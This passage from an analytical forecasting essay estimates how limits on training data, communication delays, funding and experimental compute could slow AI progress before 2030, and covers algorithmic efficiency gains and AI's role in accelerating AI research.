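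Reinforcement learning can therefore replace a lot of training text for mathematics and programming. A forecaster should be much less confident that it can do so for work that a program can't score.

### Why training steps take time

Developers train a model on one batch of text at a time, adjusting its parameters after each batch and using the adjusted values for the next. Each batch passes through the network's layers in order and then back again. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can start. Light takes a microsecond to travel 200 metres through fibre, and network equipment and the start of each calculation add several more microseconds.

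Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out the largest run that these delays allow. If a model has $L$ blocks of layers, each needs two calculations on the way forward and two on the way back, and each calculation takes at least $\tau$ seconds, then a step takes at least $4L\tau$. With $b$ tokens per batch and $t$ seconds for the whole run, and 20 tokens per parameter as before, the limit is

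$$C_{\text{max}} = \frac{6}{20}\left(\frac{b\,t}{4L\tau}\right)^2$$

With 100 blocks and a delay of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the largest possible training run is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, over 20,000 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

Well before that, chips would start to sit idle at times because data reaches them too slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that with Nvidia's H100 and its usual network, chips would fall below 80% of their normal efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only 21 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. Past this point, more chips still help, but each one adds less. Faster networks could raise the threshold to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and Nvidia has since increased the number of chips it links at its highest speed from 8 to 72.

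Larger batches would raise both limits, since the same data would need fewer steps. They help only up to a point, because a batch is a sample that shows roughly which way to adjust the parameters, and once the sample is large enough, more data hardly changes the answer. A common approximation for the progress made in one step is

$$\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{max}}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{max}}$ is the progress from an infinitely large batch and $b_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. A batch of exactly $b_{\text{crit}}$ gives half the maximum. Doubling it takes twice the compute but gives only a third more progress.

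The estimates depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it rises with the sixth root of training compute. If it rises with the cube root, as DeepSeek found for its own models, the efficiency threshold moves from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which is too high to matter. *Power Lines* (2025) cites experiments on a small model in which the critical batch size grew with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. Since data grows with the square root of compute, the critical batch size would grow with about the fourth root of compute, which is between the two assumptions. The threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is therefore probably too low, though extrapolating this far from small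 models is risky.

Developers can also start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this with a one-billion-parameter model and got a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps. If the same saving held for the largest models, the hard limit would triple. Longer runs would help too, but Epoch AI expects runs may stop getting longer around 2027.

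Reinforcement learning also has a delay, because a model has to finish an attempt before training can use the result. If each attempt at a long programming task took ten hours, a 100-day run would have time for only 240 rounds in sequence. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones end, but the new attempts then come from a slightly outdated model. Even 240 rounds may be enough, since Cheng and colleagues got their gains in mathematics from 200 training steps.

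### When to apply a discount before 2030

Starting from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would reach each limit at about these dates:

| Limit | Size of run (FLOP) | Trend continues (4.3-fold a year) | Growth halves (2.1-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text runs out, with five times the usual tokens per parameter | 6 × 10^27 | End of 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Chips begin to lose efficiency | 2 × 10^28 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
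| Text runs out, with the usual ratio | 5 × 10^28 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| Delays stop larger runs | 2 × 10^31 | Mid-2033 | 2040 |

An estimate that doesn't require a training run above 6 × 10^27 FLOP should not be discounted for training data or communication delays. If it requires a larger run, the discount for data depends on the kind of work. Where a program can check the results, a forecaster can assume that using machine-written data would double the cost of the run and add a delay of up to six months. Where results are hard to check, the forecaster can assume that progress slows to half its previous rate once text runs out. A capability due at the end of 2029 on the fastest path would then arrive six months late if text ran out in mid-2029, and two years late if it ran out at the end of 2027. The shorter delay is more likely, because developers can make the text last longer by going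 back to fewer tokens per parameter. A forecaster who has already lowered the estimate because AI lacks a method for work that is hard to check should not apply this discount as well.

Communication delays matter only for an estimate that depends on a single very large run. By the end of 2029, the largest run on the fastest path would be about six times the size at which H100s begin to lose efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that efficiency then falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so the run would get 1.5 to 1.8 times less compute than planned. That is a loss of four or five months, and the loss would probably be smaller with newer networks. The hard limit is more than 100 times larger than that run, so the limit justifies no discount before 2030.

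## Estimating how long spending can keep growing

Even if the industry can supply enough chips and power for a compute path, somebody has to pay for them. To test whether a path is affordable, a forecaster can start with how fast spending would have to grow:

$$s = \frac{g}{p}$$

where $s$ is yearly growth in spending, $g$ is yearly growth in compute, and $p$ is yearly growth in the compute that a dollar buys. Estimates of $p$ are around 1.3 to 1.4. At 1.4, spending has to grow 3.1-fold a year for compute to grow 4.3-fold, and 1.5-fold a year for compute to grow 2.1-fold. On the slowest path, where compute grows 1.4-fold, spending doesn't have to grow at all. The rule fits total compute best, since a developer can also give its largest run a bigger share of its chips.

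### What companies spend and earn

Most of the money comes from a few cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditures (long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. With Oracle included, the total rose from $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026.

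That is about 2.5% of US GDP, but some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, counts only spending within the US on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings. This spending was also 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Klein's figure includes computers for every purpose, so the 1.2-point rise is probably a better guide to AI's share of US output.

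The companies can no longer cover all of this spending from their own businesses. Free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) at Fitzgerald's four companies fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. If the cash from their businesses did not grow, they would need at least $200 billion of outside money to spend $1 trillion in 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures and private loans, which let the companies build more but make it harder to see who would lose money if AI demand fell.

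AI developers' revenue has grown even faster than this spending. The usual measure is the run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was about $40 billion. By Todd's count, the two companies together passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company at only $38 billion in September 2026.

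*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $81 billion by November. OpenAI's was about $50 billion. The total of $131 billion is approximate because the companies may not measure revenue in the same way, but growth has clearly slowed. The total rose about 3.5-fold in the first seven months of 2026 and 1.25-fold in the next four. At the recent pace, it would roughly double every year, which is still faster than capital spending is growing.

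The $800 billion of spending buys assets that last for years, so its cost should be spread over those years before it is compared with revenue of $131 billion. Google puts 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last seven to 40. If all $800 billion were split this way and data centres lasted 20 years, these assets would lose about $100 billion of value a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together added about that much annual revenue in 2026. They also have to pay for staff and electricity, but the cloud companies earn money from AI in other ways too. By this rough test, the 2026 spending could pay for itself. If spending reached $1.1 trillion in 2027, the industry would need about $140 billion more revenue a year.

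### How many years of growth fit under a ceiling

Suppose that spending is now $S$ a year and grows by a factor $s$, while the most that companies can afford is $B$ a year and grows by a factor $b$. Spending reaches the ceiling after

$$n = \frac{\log(B/S)}{\log(s/b)}$$

years. Without revenue growth, $b$ is 1. If revenue raises the ceiling as fast as spending grows, spending never reaches it.

One possible ceiling is 5% of US GDP, or about $1.6 trillion. This is a generous limit by historical standards. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned American buildout would average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, which would already be a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms took. Starting from $800 billion in 2026, the number of years left is:

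| Growth in spending | Ceiling stays fixed | Ceiling rises 20% a year | Ceiling rises 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (present rate) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 1.4-fold (forecast for 2027) | 2.1 | 4.5 | Never reached |

Without revenue growth, spending could keep growing at its present rate only until about the end of 2027. Raising the ceiling from 5% to 10% of GDP would add just 1.2 years. With 50% revenue growth, spending could keep growing at its present rate until about 2030, but companies would then be spending about $7.5 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of US GDP. They could hardly do that unless AI was already taking over a large part of the economy.

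A forecaster can also price a compute path directly. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 1 GW AI campus at about $41 billion. AI chips needed roughly 23 GW of extra power in 2026, which at that price comes to $940 billion, reasonably close to the reported spending. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency improved as it has recently, the bill would be:

| Year | Power to add | Cost | Share of US GDP |
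|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 GW | $1.6 trillion | 5% |
| 2028 | 75 GW | $3.1 trillion | 9% |
| 2029 | 140 GW | $5.7 trillion | 16% |
| 2030 | 260 GW | $10.7 trillion | 27% |

If power supply instead limited AI to 150 GW in 2030, companies would have to add 105 GW in four years. That would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, plus replacing old chips. Companies could cover this even if their spending almost stopped growing after 2027. Money and power would therefore both start to limit growth around 2028, so a forecaster should not apply a full discount for each.

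On the fastest path, the largest training run of 2030 would alone need 10 GW, which would cost about $410 billion, twice what Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, so a few companies could afford such a cluster over several years if they made it their main project. If growth in training compute halved, the run would need only 0.5 GW and cost about $20 billion, which OpenAI or Anthropic could pay from money it already has.

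### Lead times and cautious investors

Spending could also slow before it reaches any such ceiling. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of compute and wants $1 trillion worth. It could buy $10 billion worth, see how well the resulting products sell, then buy $100 billion worth before going further. If sales disappointed after the $100 billion purchase, investors would have risked about $110 billion instead of $1 trillion.

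This caution causes delays, which are longer for larger stages. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of about six months for up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, and four to five years at $300 billion, which would require new chip factories. On average, each tenfold increase adds about a year. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move that to about 2032. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate from one stage to the next and gets about 2035.

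Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be about half as large. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also learn to predict what a larger model will earn before it goes on sale.

Anthropic's accounts show how expensive lead times can be for a company whose sales grow faster than it planned. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it had to rent $5.0 billion of compute at short notice. Such compute costs much more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was a main reason for the quarter's operating loss.

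Developers have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected, though. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about eleven times its yearly revenue, and much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. The argument about lead times has held up better than the argument about small steps.

### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

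Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Nesov compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abilene, Texas, for 2026. The Abilene system has about 160 times the computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year, and costs $22 billion to $28 billion. The cost of the largest system has been growing 2.35-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure probably out of reach.

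Once funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028 training systems would have become about 2,000 times more powerful. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

$$\frac{\log 2000}{\log 1.4} \approx 22.6 \text{ years}$$

and so lasts until about 2050.

Amazon alone is spending more this year than Nesov's figure for 2028, so that figure looks easy to afford. But $770 billion is roughly what the five largest spenders together will spend on everything in 2026. If extra revenue let developers afford a system twice as expensive as Nesov assumed, growth at this pace would last only about ten months longer.

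Commenters on Nesov's post mostly dispute how severe the slowdown would be. One points out that Nvidia makes very large profits on its chips, and that competition could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov answers that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expects chip factories to keep expanding, so that compute would grow 1.56-fold a year and the same 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

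A third reply is that capabilities would not slow down immediately, because developers need time to learn how to use their newest systems well. If compute growth fell sharply by 2029, the slowdown in capabilities might not become obvious until 2031 or 2032. On this view, even a correct forecast of a funding limit in 2029 would be a weak reason to discount an estimate for 2030.

### Exponential and linear growth

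Nesov assumes that spending grows exponentially and then stops growing, but growth could also fade gradually. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks when AI might be able to do all work that people can do remotely. Erdil estimates that such work pays about $20 trillion a year, and extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to that level.

Nvidia's revenue was then about $160 billion a year, so it had to double about seven times. If the first doubling takes a year, the seven take:

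| Kind of growth | Time for each doubling | Two doublings | Seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Same as the last | 2 years | 7 years |
| Intermediate | 1.4 times the last | 2.4 years | 26 years |
| Linear | Twice the last | 3 years | 127 years |

Erdil thought the linear path was too pessimistic, although Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen steadily, by about $20 billion each quarter, since early 2023. He favoured the intermediate path, partly because internet companies' revenue growth had slowed after a decade of rapid growth. Their revenue doubled every year between 1990 and 2000, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

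The choice between these paths matters much more for a forecast of 2045 than for one of 2028. It is hard to tell from recent spending which path the industry is on. Spending by the four largest cloud companies rose by roughly $300 billion in 2026. If they spend the forecast $1 trillion in 2027, the increase will be about $270 billion, which looks more linear than exponential. But in January 2026 they planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October the figure was about 14% higher. If the 2027 forecast proves too low by the same proportion, the increase will be about $400 billion and growth will still look exponential.

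### How success and disappointment feed back into funding

Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps developers build better AI. TickerTrends (2026), a firm that tracks company revenues, estimates that OpenAI's run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. The timing is consistent with the model having caused the rise, though one launch isn't enough to prove it.

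Revenue also depends on having enough chips to serve customers. Erdil calculated in 2025 that the industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, despite much better models. OpenAI earned about $12,000 per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. If revenue per chip stays about the same, a developer short of chips will also be short of the revenue it needs to buy more.

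Investors strengthen the loop by paying for compute that current revenue could not. Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), which would pay for about 2 GW of data centres. But investors' mood can change quickly. A few weeks before the offering, some had suggested a valuation of $2 trillion. AI stocks then fell, and Anthropic set a price range that topped out at $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). By 4 December the shares were 45% above their offer price.

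OpenAI shows the loop working in the other direction. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays reports that the company's revenue run rate hardly changed in October and November and was 20% below its internal target. Early users disliked some aspects of GPT-6.2, its newest model, and OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. On the day of the reports, shares in the computing provider CoreWeave fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though a Senate hearing with its chief executive had also unsettled investors.

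Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry, especially when some customers may be moving to its competitors. But Anthropic's growth has slowed too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter after rising 144% in the second, and that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

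OpenAI could survive a bad year, since it expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and has $130 billion in cash, enough for almost three years at that rate. If its losses doubled every year, however, the money would run out in early 2028. A developer that plans to grow very fast is therefore more exposed to a loss of investor confidence than one that could stop expanding and cover its costs from revenue.

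### How steep a fall would be

People who discussed *AI 2027* in 2025 disagreed about what would happen if the money ran short. One critic expected progress to slow sharply, because investors eventually want profits and a leading developer's research budget for 2028 would exceed all the venture capital that went into business software worldwide in 2024. The critic thought AI that outperforms the best programmers might well arrive by 2027 if current growth could produce it by then, but might not arrive until the mid-2030s if it needed one more year of growth.

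One of the forecasters behind the scenario expected investment to fall off less sharply, because AI that was nearly good enough would already earn a lot and attract more funding. Events so far have favoured this view. The critic doubted that OpenAI could ever again raise as much as it just had, but Anthropic has since raised twice as much in a single offering. But this happened while revenue was soaring, and the cliff argument is about what happens when revenue disappoints.

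Another participant pointed out that developers lose money largely because they spend heavily on research. If progress slowed for everyone, they could all cut research without losing customers to a rival. Data centres would also keep running, because operating one over its lifetime adds only 10% to 20% to the cost of building it. An owner who can't recover the building cost still gains by renting out the chips cheaply. Rents could fall to 20% or 30% of the level needed to pay for construction, which would help any developer that rents its compute. The critic replied that developers who own their chips would still bear the loss, and that chipmakers would lose skills and production capacity if orders stopped.

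Total compute would keep growing even if spending fell sharply, because new chips would add to existing ones that still work. If spending halves in 2027 and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as in 2026, companies will buy 23 million H100-equivalents, down from 33 million in 2026. The total would still grow 1.4-fold, from 53 million to 76 million, compared with 1.9-fold if spending stayed the same. Even a severe fall in funding would slow growth only to roughly the slowest of the three compute paths, and compute would stop growing only if purchases almost completely stopped.

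## Checking what can replace missing compute

Even if spending fell and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, AI would keep improving. Developers could find more efficient methods, run their models for longer on each problem, or put more research effort into the experiments that remained possible, though each of these also needs compute. A compute shortage justifies a discount only for the lost progress that these substitutes can't make up.

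### How fast methods improve

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers compare the compute that an old method and a new one need to reach the same error:

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute that the old method uses and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the compute that the new one needs to match it.

Retraining a decade's worth of models would be very expensive, so the best-known estimates rely on published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to 230 language models and let the compute needed for a given error fall over time. It found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The check of the Biological Anchors forecast against Epoch AI's data gave a gain of about threefold per year.

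These rates may be somewhat too high. Newer models were also larger, so a fit to past models can count gains from scale as gains from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this would cut the total gain between 2012 and 2023 from 22,000-fold to roughly 2,200-fold, or about twofold a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

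Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the actual total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

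Most of the rest depended on scale. The researchers also trained LSTMs, the standard design for language models before the transformer, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more text added another factor of 3.7. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. On a log scale, 88% of it came from these two changes, whose value depends on scale.

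The scaling law shows how an advantage can grow in this way. If error falls as $C^{-b_{\text{old}}}$ with the old method and as $C^{-b_{\text{new}}}$ with the new one, then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - b_{\text{old}}/b_{\text{new}}}$$

When $b_{\text{new}}$ is larger than $b_{\text{old}}$, the gain rises with compute even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues consider a modern transformer design whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Its efficiency appears to improve 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

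A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow while efficiency keeps tripling every year may therefore be too optimistic. Suppose growth in training compute halves on a log scale, from 4.3-fold to 2.1-fold a year. Efficiency gains would stay at threefold a year if none of them depend on compute growth, fall to 2.3-fold if half of them do, and fall to 1.7-fold if all of them do. Scarce compute could also make good ideas harder to recognise, because an improvement that matters at large scale may look worthless in a small-scale test.

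The 88% is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Better settings might also make LSTMs work well at scale, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

By Epoch AI's estimate, reasoning lets a model match one with ten times the training by using about ten times as much compute per answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many answers people want. Let $T$ be the compute for training a large model and $I$ the compute for answering all its users' questions. A model with a tenth of the training that thinks ten times as long uses

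$$\frac{T}{10} + 10\,I$$

instead of $T + I$. This saves compute only if $I$ is less than a tenth of $T$.

If inference over a model's lifetime uses about as much compute ($I$) as training ($T$), as Epoch AI expects, the smaller model would need five times as much total compute as the larger one. But if a developer uses the model only for a few hard problems, and $I$ is a hundredth of $T$, the smaller model needs only a fifth as much. Longer thinking is therefore a good substitute for training compute when the goal is to show that AI can do a task at all, but a poor one when millions of people want to use the AI every day. An estimate of when AI will first complete a month-long programming project needs a smaller discount for scarce training compute than an estimate of when ordinary companies will be able to afford to use AI for such projects.

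Longer thinking also has to be useful. One way to use the extra compute is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a test. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$, that is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. If $p$ is one in a million, 500 attempts are nearly useless, and only better training or better methods will help. Without a reliable test, the developer may have a correct answer among the 500 without knowing which one it is.

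### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Developers could also respond to a shortage by researching better methods. That research needs people, or AI, to think of ideas and write the code, and compute to run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the leading developers are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

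Economists describe this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research output $R$ from labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ is

$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\gamma K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\gamma) L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)} & \text{if } \sigma \neq 1 \\ K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \sigma = 1 \end{cases}$$

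where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. If the two weights are equal and compute stays fixed, extra labour has these effects:

| Substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($\sigma = 2$) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| Intermediate ($\sigma = 1$) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| Hard ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
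| None ($\sigma = 0$) | No change | No change | No change |

If labour can't easily replace compute, researchers soon have far more ideas than they can test. Any $\sigma$ below 1 limits how much extra labour can raise output, but the limit is very high if $\sigma$ is only slightly below 1. At 0.8, unlimited labour could multiply output 16 times. So the fact that research needs compute doesn't by itself show that extra researchers would achieve little.

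Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The higher $\sigma$ is, the more compute companies buy for each researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If its relative price fell to a tenth, a company would use 100 times as much compute per researcher if $\sigma$ were 2, and the same amount if $\sigma$ were 0.

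They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which means very easy substitution. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they got −0.10. $\sigma$ can't be negative in this model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

The results differ because models were growing. Each unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies responded by using far more of it per researcher. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so near-full-size experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that more staff could not replace them.

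The data are too limited to show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They had a ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, reportedly one to three, and applied it to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of experiments each company could run was constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the −0.10 badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models.

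### The argument about fixed hardware

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, research labour could grow very quickly while the number of chips stayed the same. Tom Davidson, who updated the Biological Anchors model in 2023, thinks this could speed up progress a great deal before compute became the limit. Researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. As methods improve, the same chips can also train more models of a given ability. Davidson doubts that measurements of $\sigma$ from ordinary industries apply here, because none of those industries has had its labour grow a thousandfold while its equipment stayed fixed.

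Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are much more sceptical. They think researchers eventually have to test ideas in large experiments. They also point out that compute and the number of researchers grew together in the past, so past progress doesn't show what more researchers could have done without more compute. Erdil and colleagues had found that returns to software research might be high enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but Whitfill and Wu point out that this calculation applies only if labour can easily replace compute.

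How far small experiments can make up for missing compute depends on how well they predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a developer with enough compute for one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative, it can run a thousand of them instead. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Erdil and Besiroglu on this point, because the most valuable improvements were the hardest to see at small scale. But the transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM even in a small test, so researchers would hardly have missed its advantage.

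AI researchers, like experiments, need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference compute, experimental compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. If a developer with a fixed number of chips moved half of its experimental compute to running AI researchers, it could run only half as many experiments. It would then have twice as many ideas to test per experiment, even if the AI researchers contributed no new ideas.

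### What AI has already done for AI research

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that extra research labour speeds up progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but the figure ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4-fold if models from other developers are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

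Researchers must have become much more than twice as productive to cause this doubling. Cotra (2026) works backwards from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better methods are only one part of effective compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and $\sigma$ is 1, that requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the increase. Ideas have also become harder to find during the year, so Cotra guesses that the multiple is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

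The same numbers are evidence against compute being very hard to replace with labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, methods could improve 2.5 times as fast only if $\sigma$ was above about 0.57, however much labour was added. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

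But experimental compute was not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is compute. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share was below half. On this view, AI would have sped up progress less if Anthropic had been unable to get more chips.

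Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

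Both statements could be true. AI may be doing a large share of the work people used to do while progress continues at its old pace, because the remaining problems are harder or other steps take most of the time. If coding took 30% of a project and AI made it ten times faster, the whole project would go only 1.4 times faster. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking several weeks later, about newer models, and had a commercial reason to sound impressive.

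Work that only people can do sets a limit of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that if AI can do a fraction $\alpha$ of research tasks and $\sigma$, here between tasks, is below 1, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is the human labour available. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit is 4 times the original capacity if AI can do half the tasks and 100 times if it can do 90%. A lab that still needs people for many steps may therefore gain little from more chips for its AI researchers.

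### Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers have kept building strong models. Their work is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a developer has less compute than its rivals.

The size of their deficit is uncertain. The US has received about 72% of AI computing power since 2022, so it has at least 2.6 times as much as China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the US had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, a fivefold difference. The gap between the best-equipped American and Chinese companies may be larger, since American capacity is concentrated in a few companies.

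If Chinese developers had equally good methods and their compute grew just as fast, a deficit of $D$ would put them behind by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log D}{\log g}$$

years, where $g$ is yearly growth in effective compute. With $g = 12$ (fourfold growth in compute and threefold in efficiency), the expected lags are:

| Compute deficit | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 5-fold | 8 months |
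| 10-fold | 11 months |
| 20-fold | 14 months |

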